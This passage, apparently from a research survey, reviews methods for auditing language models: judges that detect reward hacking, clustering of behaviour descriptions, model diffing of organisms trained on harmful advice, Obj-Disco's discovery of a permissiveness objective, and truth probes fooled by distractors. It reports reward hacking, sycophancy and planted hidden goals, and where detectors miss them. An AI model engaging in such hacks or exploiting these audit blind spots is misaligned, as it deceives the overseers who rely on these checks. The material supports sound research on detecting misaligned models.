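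A difference between groups may also be harmless. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that ten agents could be identified from their working habits alone, so a map of several models will probably have many highlighted regions that reflect only style. Zhong and colleagues accept this and leave the reviewer to judge whether a difference is harmless.

### Showing a judge several runs at once

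Once a reviewer has found a kind of misbehaviour, a model judge can look for more of it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from their ImpossibleBench map to a judge's instructions, which already told it to look for cheating. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating runs GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have drawn its attention away from other forms of cheating.

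Comparison can also help a judge that has no examples. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark unrelated to the detector of the same name. It has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records for the benchmark, and three software engineers checked them. The researchers showed a judge either one record or a "cluster" of up to ten. These clusters were batches put together for the test, not groups found by a clustering algorithm.

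GPT-5.2 scored 45% on single records and 63% on batches. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for finding hacks and for finding honest records. A judge that called all 517 records honest would score 33%, so 45% is a weak result. That baseline depends on the mix of records and rises to 47% if nine in ten are honest, so a fair comparison needs the same mix on both sides. The batch score might also be higher because one model wrote both the hacks and the honest sessions, and reading them side by side could expose differences in how it writes the two.

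Judges were better at naming the kind of hack when more of the runs in the batch were honest, as expected if they rely on contrast. But an evaluator who doesn't yet know which runs are honest can't make sure a batch includes more of them, and late in training most runs may be hacks.

Deshpande and colleagues found that judges did well on mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, and poorly on those that depend on context, such as using leaked information. Copying a repair from a project's history probably belongs to the second kind. The command is ordinary and is cheating only because the history contains the answer, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the action routine when judging it in isolation.

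## Grouping written descriptions of what responses do

Hodoscope summarises actions before mapping them, but other methods rely much more on written descriptions. They use a language model to describe what is notable about each response, then group the descriptions or select the ones that best explain the data. The results are easy to read because they are already in words. But the describing model is usually given only the text of the response, so any reasons it gives for the response are guesses.

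### Lists of features

In an exploratory project on 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini, researchers split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's chain of thought and its replies. They had a language model list 10 to 20 notable features of each piece without seeing the other pieces. Features ranged from the plain, such as the use of bullet points, to the interpretive, such as sycophancy. The researchers embedded the features and clustered them separately for the three kinds of text, then had a model read 100 features from each cluster and name it. They ended up with about 20,000 features.

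Some of the chain-of-thought clusters would interest a safety researcher. One contained thoughts about how many tokens Gemini could still write, and another contained thoughts about whether a scenario was real or role-play. The researchers had no known labels to compare the clusters with, but they tested whether features of the user's messages predicted features of the thoughts and replies, and found that mostly they didn't. The best predictions were obvious ones, such as replies about HTTP status codes (F1 of 0.89) and replies in Portuguese (0.85).

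Low scores are hard to interpret here because the describer mentions only some of a response's features. Suppose one kind of request always produced a flattering reply, but the describer mentioned the flattery only half the time. Even a perfect rule for predicting flattery would have an F1 of only 0.67.

Sparse autoencoders also produce lists of features, but from activations. They typically find thousands of active features in a conversation, while a describer lists 20 or 30. Each autoencoder feature is a direction in the activations, so researchers can steer the model with it. A written feature has no direct connection to the model's computation, but it is easier to understand, covers a whole reply instead of a single token, and requires no access to the model's internals.

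### Goals that users state

Descriptions work best when the text contains the thing being described. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra et al., 2025) groups conversations by "latent goal", meaning the user's goal rather than the model's, such as buying a product or fixing a database query. Users generally say what they want, so describing their goals is mostly a matter of summarising.

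LLM-guided clustering starts by embedding a summary of each conversation that states a single goal. K-means then sorts the summaries into more clusters than the analyst expects to need. A language model describes each cluster after reading ten summaries from inside it and ten from outside. The algorithm embeds these descriptions, finds the two most similar ones and asks the language model whether to merge their clusters. If the answer is yes, the model also writes a new description for the merged cluster. The process ends when no remaining pair should merge, so the analyst sets only the maximum number of clusters.

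Soroka and colleagues checked whether repeated runs gave the same clusters, but did not compare the clusters with known goals. The clusters were stable on three of five datasets. The exceptions were programming help and insurance underwriting, where there are several reasonable ways to group the conversations (for example, by programming language or by type of question). Having GPT-4.1 label conversations one at a time was less stable because the labels depended on the order of the conversations.

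Stability is a weak test of a clustering method, because a method that always put every conversation into a single cluster would be perfectly stable. GPT-4.1 did this on a dataset of online shopping conversations, calling the cluster "Online Shopping and Purchase".

One could adapt the method by asking the describer what the assistant was trying to achieve. The merging step might then group quirks that look different but serve the same purpose, which ordinary clustering can't do. But the describer would have to infer that purpose from the responses, and a recipe with chocolate in it or a poem with an extra verse would give it no reason to mention reward models.

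### Describing how two models differ

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use descriptions to compare two models. They give both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and have Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers. Before embedding the differences, they replace "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder. Otherwise "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" might end up in different clusters.

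HDBSCAN clusters the differences, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis about behaviour. The hypothesis names whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the cluster. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, the researchers discard the cluster.

They test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the two answers without knowing which model the hypothesis names and decides which shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. If $J_i$ is 1 when the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis, −1 when it picks the other and 0 when it picks neither, then over $n$ prompts

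$$\text{frequency}=\frac{|\{i:J_i\neq0\}|}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|\{i:J_i=1\}|}{|\{i:J_i\neq0\}|}$$

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Someone looking for a hidden goal would care much more about the first.

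Kempf and colleagues tried the method on two model organisms and on two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses it produced:

| Model described | Behaviour | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Gives harmful or unethical advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
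| Gemma, trained to assume the user is female | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma, trained to assume the user is female | Invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini, preview release | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |

The method found Qwen's harmful advice even though the advice appeared on only about one prompt in 30. It did not find Gemma's assumption about users. Its hypotheses about Gemma are accurate but describe side effects of the training.

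To find out why, the researchers confirmed that the trained model assumes the user is female when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to prompt this assumption. Across 200 new answers to each of those 57, both the trained and the original Gemma made it less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The describer therefore had almost no examples of the behavior to describe, so clustering its descriptions differently would not have helped.

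The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but it marked only one as assuming a female user.

### Results against autoencoders

Kempf and colleagues ran an autoencoder-based method on the same answers. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both models' answers, and its autoencoder shows which features are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini turns these features into hypotheses. Since the features come from Llama's activations, this comparison provides little evidence about what an autoencoder could find inside the models under investigation.

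Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the two model organisms. On the Gemini releases, the autoencoder method averaged 72.3% and the description method 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three language models rated abstractness from 1 to 5, and the description method's hypotheses averaged 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder method's. For example, the description method reported that the preview release of Gemini uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more use of the pipe and hyphen characters that form a table.

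Abstract descriptions are more useful for finding goals, but they leave more room for interpretation. For example, a program can find tables by counting pipe characters, but no such count could settle whether a model is being deliberately evasive. When the researchers counted tables this way, they found them in 0.7% of answers from the stable release and 13.9% from the preview, which supports both hypotheses without relying on a judge.

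The metrics cover only the hypotheses a method produces, so neither method scored lower for missing the assumption about gender. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the differences, summarises them and judges the results, so a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful or unsupported could pass through all three stages.

### Selecting descriptions instead of grouping texts

These methods all group embeddings. Another approach is to propose many descriptions, test each one against every text, and keep a small set that fits the data well. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) starts with a stated purpose, such as sorting texts by language. One language model proposes 30 or more descriptions of possible clusters, and another decides which descriptions are true of which texts. An optimisation algorithm then selects a fixed number of descriptions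 so that each text fits about one. It adds a penalty of 1 for each text that fits none, and typically 0.5 for each description beyond the first that fits a text.

The test used 1,024 synthetic texts that varied independently in topic, language and style. When the purpose was to sort by language, selection reached an F1 of 97%. K-means on embeddings from a model given the same instruction scored 25%, slightly worse than random assignment. The same embeddings scored 77% when the purpose was to sort by topic, so they apparently represented topic regardless of the instruction. When the purpose was to sort by style, selection scored only 31%, or 45% with stronger models.

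So selection can ignore topic, which clustering embeddings often can't do, but only if the analyst names the property to sort by. Someone looking for an unknown goal can't name that property. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduced Obj-Disco, which instead selects descriptions by how well they predict a reward.

### The sum that Obj-Disco fits

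Obj-Disco needs a series of checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning and the reward used in training. The reward often comes from a reward model, which gives each answer a number without an explanation. The aim is to approximate this number with a few objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

An objective $r_n$ is a written description together with a language model that scores any answer against it, scaled here from 0 to 1. If $R^*(x,y)$ is the true reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, Obj-Disco looks for at most $k$ objectives and weights $w_n\ge0$ that minimise

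$$\text{Obj-Error}=\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left(R^*(x,y)-\sum_{n=1}^{k}w_n\,r_n(x,y)\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$. The expression measures how far the weighted sum typically is from the true reward, averaged over the checkpoints. Weights can't be negative, so an objective to reduce something has to say so in its description.

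Nobody can search every possible description, so the algorithm adds one objective at a time:

1. It draws 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which the current sum predicts the reward worst.
2. A proposer, GPT-4o-mini by default, reads the answers from every checkpoint for three prompts at a time. It suggests two objectives that the model "appears to be optimizing for", and it sees the objectives already chosen so that it can avoid repeating them.
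3. A judge scores the answers against each suggestion. The algorithm picks the suggestion that reduces the error most, fitting the weights on earlier checkpoints and measuring the error on later ones.
4. The suggestion joins the list if it passes two checks, one on whether other models score it similarly and one on whether its average score follows a predictable trend during training.

An invented example shows why the algorithm concentrates on errors. Each answer scores 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

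| Answer to a harmful request | Detailed | Permissive | Reward | Error using detail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, complies | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.15 |
| Long, refuses | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Short, complies | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Short, refuses | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

If we allow a constant in the sum, detail alone predicts the reward with a typical error of 0.15 and permissiveness alone with a typical error of 0.25, so the algorithm picks detail first. The remaining errors are positive for every answer that complies and negative for every refusal, so adding permissiveness removes them. The reward is then 0.1 + 0.5 × detail + 0.3 × permissiveness.

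K-means would have to put each answer in a single cluster. With two clusters, it might separate long answers from short ones and miss permissiveness. In Obj-Disco, a long answer that complies counts towards both the length and permissiveness objectives, and two answers can score alike on an objective even if their subjects and wording are unrelated. The method is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than to clustering, except that it already has the reward and searches for a readable version of it.

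That also limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. The selected objectives describe what the reward favoured among the model's answers. A model trained on this reward might have acquired those objectives or the single goal of getting a high reward.

### Tests with known rewards

Chen and colleagues first used rewards they had written themselves. For summaries, the reward was an equal mix of thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language, as scored by a language model. They trained Llama and Qwen models on it, ran Obj-Disco, and then trained new models on the objectives it had found. They called their measure of success Model-Fit:

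$$\text{Model-Fit}=\frac{\text{average true reward after training on the discovered objectives}}{\text{average true reward after training on the true reward}}$$

Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90% both with known rewards and with several openly available reward models. A simpler method, which asks the proposer for all the objectives at once, sometimes came close, but its results varied more.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because Model-Fit doesn't subtract what the model could do before training. If a model scores 0.7 before training and the fully trained model scores 0.8, the model would have a Model-Fit of 88% before learning anything. The zero point of a reward model's scores is also usually arbitrary. If the average rewards are 2 and 4, Model-Fit is 50%, but adding 20 to every reward raises it to 92% without changing the ranking of answers. The comparison between methods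 is better evidence, since they were all measured on the same scale.

The wrong objectives can also have a high Model-Fit. For example, detailed answers tend to be long, so a model trained to write longer answers may earn much of a reward meant for detail. In a test with three known objectives, the researchers asked for five. The first three closely matched the known objectives, and the other two were narrower variants. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the test suited the method because the reward was a weighted sum of written descriptions.

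### Finding an unwanted incentive

In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a public reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. One run of Obj-Disco returned three objectives: more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The researchers read answers from the final checkpoint to confirm that it showed the unwanted behaviours.

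They repeated the analysis 34 times and had a language model check whether any objective in each run was clearly misaligned:

| Method | Runs with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 objectives proposed in advance | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts | 32.4% |
| Choosing from 3 objectives proposed in advance | 23.5% |
| Proposing and filtering repeatedly | 20.6% |
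| Proposing all objectives at once | 0% |

Concentrating on poorly predicted prompts probably helps, although the difference from random prompts narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference from the list of 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Chen and colleagues call that list manually curated, but according to their appendix, a language model proposed the objectives and automatic checks filtered them. Much of the success may therefore come from having a varied set of candidates.

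An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. Different runs can also give conflicting results. Another published run included the objective "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03, which is nearly the opposite of the permissiveness objective. Both could be true of different prompts, but an auditor who saw only the second would be falsely reassured.

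The researchers also tested a repair by replacing a misaligned objective in a list of discovered objectives with an instruction to reduce harmful advice, then training on the new list. None of ten further Obj-Disco runs found a misaligned objective. If the detection rate were still 58.8%, this would happen about once in 7,000 attempts, so the model had almost certainly changed. However, the new training used the written objectives instead of the original reward model. The researchers don't report a control trained on the original list, so the change may be partly due to dropping that reward model.

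Using every checkpoint seemed to help. The full method found misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, compared with one of four for a version that used only the first and last checkpoints, but four runs are too few to be sure.

### What people made of the objectives

Chen and colleagues ran three studies with online participants. In one, 16 people read an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four answers from other models. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, the one trained on objectives proposed all at once 27.1%, the untrained model 20.6% and the remaining model 16.7%. Chance is 25%, so training on the discovered objectives reproduced something readers could recognise, though not reliably.

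In another study, 20 people saw examples of answers changing over training and had to pick the objective behind them from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples that Obj-Disco had selected, compared with 25.5% with random examples. The selected examples helped, but people still chose wrong most of the time, which is a problem if the goal is to help them understand what training rewarded.

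The third study compared human scores with the judge's scores for the same answers and objectives. The correlation was 0.497, so one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. This matters because every weight in Obj-Disco depends on the judge's scores.

The automatic check on interpretability would not catch this, because it uses no people. It compares GPT-4o-mini's scores with the mean of scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, and allows an average gap of 0.15. GPT-4o-mini therefore supplies half of the scores it is checked against. If it gives the same scores both times, the two models can differ by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 and still pass.

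The check on trends is even looser. It allows an average squared error of 0.12, or a typical error of about 0.35 on the same scale. Few objectives would fail it, since average scores seldom change that much during training.

### Motives that the describer adds

Obj-Disco's proposer has to describe every change as something the model is optimising for. One of its published objectives is "maximize repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers". Kempf and colleagues also found repetition in their trained Gemma, but their method described it as a tendency, and they treated it as a side effect of training. It seems unlikely that either model was optimising for repetition. The difference in wording probably comes from the instructions each method gives for writing descriptions.

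Those instructions can also suggest particular findings. The proposer's prompt gives "Maximize harmful content" as an example of good phrasing. The example can't explain why Obj-Disco found more misaligned objectives than methods using the same prompt, but it may have raised the rate of such objectives for all of them. The Gemini project gave its describer a list of sample features that included the model being depressed.

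In the sycophancy experiments, GPT-4o-mini confused conflict avoidance with harmony, which is direct evidence that describers misread motives. The cube solution that relied on a planted hint would probably mislead a describer too, because "corrects its own mistake" accurately describes the text but wrongly explains how the model got the answer.

Testing descriptions on new prompts guards against imaginary behaviour. If Kempf and colleagues' describer invented a difference between two models, a blind judge using that description would be right only about half the time. But the judge would probably give the same verdicts for "this model gives shorter answers" as for "this model gives shorter answers to save effort", so both hypotheses would have the same accuracy.

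The same applies to fitting a reward. "Be thorough" and "appear thorough to graders" would get nearly equal scores on most answers, so Obj-Disco would have no good basis for choosing between them. Training a new model on one of them wouldn't show which is right, because a reward based on the other would teach almost the same behaviour. Repeated runs could agree just because the describer makes the same guess each time, and human readers could be misled by the same text.

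As with the coin and the door, researchers would need a case where being thorough and appearing thorough lead to different behaviour, such as work the model believes nobody will check. They could also run these methods on models with a planted objective and count how often the description includes the objective itself instead of its symptoms. Kempf and colleagues come closest to this with their Gemma model, whose planted assumption hardly ever appeared in the text.

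## Groups that follow the wrong distinction

The assumption planted in Gemma hardly appeared in the data, but clustering can also miss a property that is clearly present if another property varies more. The best-studied example is the attempt to find which statements a model represents as true.

Models sometimes repeat popular misconceptions or tell users what they want to hear, even if their activations contain the right answer. A probe could read the truth from the activations, but training one normally requires labelled statements, and people can only label statements they know to be true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use logical consistency instead of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way.

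### Consistency in place of labels

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), uses *contrast pairs*. For the question "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the added word doesn't separate them by itself. A probe then gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

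$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if it assigns 0.5 to both, and zero if it assigns 1 to one and 0 to the other.

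*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that researchers train the probe without labels but use them to measure its accuracy. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so researchers also use the labels to choose the direction that agrees with them better.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. The two terms of the loss are then

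$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ must be 0. The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, but it detects only whether the number of letters is even.

They also proved that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. The proof uses a version of the loss's second term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, we replace both of its outputs with 1 minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum is still 0.1 away from 1, and each output is as close to 0 or 1 as before, so the loss stays the same.

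These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can always represent them or that training would find them. In practice, the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a feature other than truth is prominent.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and a collection of film reviews. Each contrast pair was one review with two endings, one calling its sentiment positive and the other negative. They compared CCS with k-means, which sorted the differences between paired activations into two clusters, and with a method that split those differences along their first principal component. On ordinary prompts, all three recovered the sentiment of the reviews well.

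The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, about 50%. K-means and the principal component method grouped the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and in many runs it perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

Real data is unlikely to contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added to the prompt the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. Alice called the review positive or negative at random. All three methods again failed to recover the sentiment, and instead predicted Alice's opinion accurately. A map of the activations showed two large groups for her opinion, each containing smaller groups for the sentiment, and the methods had found the larger distinction.

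Farquhar and colleagues note that these clusters might reflect only whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. Their data fit both explanations.

The effect depended on the dataset and the model. On a topic classification dataset, k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla's activations with the random words added, because the right answers were more prominent on that dataset. On the same dataset with T5, a smaller model, the unsupervised methods were near chance, although a classifier trained with labels could do the task. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similarly clear effect. Current assistants have had far more training of this kind, so they may be less affected by such distractions, but these experiments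 don't show whether they are.

Another test added no distraction. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally improved accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions, especially for k-means and the principal component method. Without labels, an analyst would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

The consistency condition also seemed to contribute little. CCS and the principal component method, which ignores consistency, agreed more often than expected for two independent methods of the same accuracy. Their results apparently depended mostly on the contrast pairs.

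Farquhar and colleagues expect future conditions to have similar problems, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Similarly, one could require a hidden goal to show up consistently across tasks, but a writing style or a habit of agreeing with the user would also meet that requirement.

### Removing the distraction first

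Surprisingly, the random words affected k-means. Both versions of a prompt end in the same word, so its contribution should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "banana", and that these don't cancel.

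In this invented example, each difference between paired activations consists of two numbers. The first depends on whether the review is positive, and the second on how the last word combines with the ending.

| Review and last word | Difference | Minus overall average | Minus average for that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, banana | (1, 5) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Negative, banana | (−1, 5) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
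| Positive, shed | (1, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Negative, shed | (−1, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) |

CCS subtracts the overall average, which leaves the second number larger than the first, so k-means would separate the "banana" reviews from the "shed" reviews. Subtracting the average for each word removes the second number, so k-means would separate positive from negative reviews.

*Cluster normalisation* does this without labels for which word appears where. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, normalise the activations within each cluster, and train the probe as before. Because one version of each pair is true and the other false, averaging should cancel the difference in truth, so the clusters should form around other features.

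On Mistral-7B, another open model, CCS correctly classified 53% of film reviews with random words added when using the usual normalisation, and about 77% with cluster normalisation. The principal component method improved from 51% to 81%, while a classifier trained with labels reached 94%. Cluster normalisation also did better on average across six models. However, it didn't make the methods less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character the model is simulating.

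Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla learned to predict her answers, though k-means was less affected. Laurito and colleagues failed to reproduce this finding on three other models, where they got accurate answers with either normalisation. Implicit opinions may therefore be less of a problem than the banana experiment suggests.

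Averaging removes the truth of the two endings but not the sentiment of the review, so the clusters could also separate positive reviews from negative ones. In the table, the average difference for positive reviews is (1, 3), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). This removes the distinction we wanted and leaves only the random word. The improvement on Mistral-7B suggests that this didn't happen often, but an analyst without labels might not notice if it did.

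Normalising within each cluster would be especially likely to remove evidence of hidden goals that depend on context. For example, if a model flatters only researchers from Anthropic, its conversations with them might form a cluster. Normalising within that cluster would remove whatever those conversations have in common, which could include the flattery.

One can use the method without knowing what the distraction is, but it requires contrast pairs whose two versions differ in the property of interest. For truth, one can write these pairs without knowing the answers, by adding "Yes" to one version and "No" to the other. For a hidden goal, one would need two versions of an answer that differ in whether they serve the goal, and writing them takes a fairly specific suspicion about what the goal is.

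### Sentences that reveal when an agent decides

The researchers in the banana experiment knew what the clusters had found because they had planted it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered sentences from ordinary reasoning, where nobody knew in advance what would vary most. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a nine-by-nine text grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move (left, right, up or down), it reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens.

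To find when the model settled on a move, the researchers cut its reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose immediately, much as TRACE does with mathematics problems. They defined *commitment* as the earliest of these points after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

The researchers averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence and sampled 25,000 sentences for clustering. They reduced each vector from 2,880 numbers to 100, which kept 78% of the variation, and ran k-means with 12 clusters. HDBSCAN had produced tighter clusters but left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. K-means assigned all of them, which the researchers needed to follow the reasoning from start to finish.

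They then compared the clusters with labels that marked each sentence as reading the grid, solving the problem, checking, or concluding. The normalised mutual information was only 0.131, partly because 12 clusters can't match four labels exactly. With equal-sized clusters and equally common labels, the highest possible score would be 0.72. The labels were also imperfect, since gpt-oss-20b had assigned them itself. When the researchers labelled 152 sentences without seeing its labels, they agreed with 91% of its "concluding" labels but only 32% of its "checking" labels. Still, 0.131 is far too low to justify calling any cluster "the solving cluster", so they referred to the clusters by number.

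The numbered clusters were still informative about commitment. The table compares sentences where the model committed to a move with control sentences at matching positions in the same decisions. It also shows how much more common than expected by chance each cluster was when the preferred move changed.

| Cluster | Share of commitment sentences | Share of control sentences | Any change of move | Good move to bad | Bad move to good |
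|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.0% | 5.9% | 1.64× | 1.48× | 1.59× |
| 9 | 11.6% | 8.4% | 1.41× | 1.45× | 1.44× |
| 5 | 15.1% | 13.5% | 1.33× | 1.26× | 1.35× |
| 6 | – | – | 1.65× | 2.07× | 1.77× |

Cluster 10 was more than twice as common at commitment as in the controls, so how far the reasoning had got doesn't fully explain the pattern. The last two columns show that cluster 6 was at least as common when the model switched to a worse move as when it switched to a better one. This is evidence against naming the cluster "noticing a mistake", as someone might have done after reading only examples where the model switched to a better move.

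These clusters would make poor detectors, though. A decision contained about 120 sentences on average, and only one was the commitment sentence. If cluster 10 makes up about 6% of all sentences, as it did in the controls, then roughly 2% of its sentences are commitment sentences, compared with 0.8% of sentences overall.

The clusters may also reflect a decision without helping to cause it. Okcu and colleagues edited activations from the last 12 tokens of reasoning, which predicted well how decided the model was, though they didn't intervene on the clusters themselves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time. Changing the text was much more effective. When the model's preference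 was below 70%, adding a sentence that called its second choice correct always switched it to that choice.

### Grouping by meaning and mechanism together

Okcu and colleagues clustered activations and looked at meaning only afterwards. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) give a model one prompt, collect hundreds of different answers, and group them by meaning and internal causes at the same time. Because every answer follows the same prompt, the groups can't come from differences in prompt wording, as they could have when each motive for sycophancy had its own system prompt.

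An embedding represents the meaning of each answer. For the internal causes, Cho and colleagues use *transcoders*, which produce features like those of sparse autoencoders while imitating part of each layer. They estimate how strongly each feature active on the prompt pushes the model towards the words of the answer. If $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $\ell_t$ is the model's score for the answer's $t$-th token, relative to the average score for all tokens, the estimate is

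$$a_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_j}$$

for an answer of $T$ tokens. They call these estimates *attributions*.

The clustering then minimises

$$H(C)+\gamma\beta D_e+(1-\gamma)\beta D_a$$

where $D_e$ is the average squared distance of the embeddings from the centre of their cluster, and $D_a$ is the corresponding average for the attributions, using absolute differences instead of squares. Answers that the model finds more probable count for more. $H(C)$ is the entropy of the clusters, which rises as the answers are spread over more of them. This is a *rate-distortion* objective, which trades a simple description against an accurate one. A higher $\beta$ gives more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on meaning.

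The algorithm starts with a single cluster. It splits a cluster when the gain in accuracy exceeds the rise in entropy, and removes one when the reverse is true. Splitting a single cluster in half raises the entropy by 0.69, so the two distance terms must fall by a total of more than 0.69 for the split to happen.

In principle, this treats rare groups better than k-means does. With squared distances, a group that makes up 1% of the answers has to be about 1.4 times as far from the others to be split off as a group that makes up half of them, compared with five times for k-means with two clusters. But the algorithm begins each proposed split by dividing a cluster into two parts of about equal probability, so it may never propose splitting off a rare group.

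Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 300 ambiguous questions and 500 answers to each. These are the results for one typical setting ($\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.5$), where lower distances are better:

| Method | Entropy | Distance in meaning | Distance in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| K-means on attributions | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 |

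Joint clustering had the lowest weighted distance in 94% of settings, but much of this advantage may come from how the cluster centres were calculated. In one setting, joint clustering put nearly all the answers in one cluster, and its distance in attributions was 18.85, compared with 29.48 for k-means with several clusters. Dividing the answers can't increase this distance if each cluster is measured from its own best centre. The k-means distances were therefore probably measured from averages, which suit squared distances, while joint clustering used medians, which suit absolute ones.

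The two kinds of distance are also on different scales. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, meaning accounts for only about 2% of the weighted distance in the first row, so attributions largely determine the clusters.

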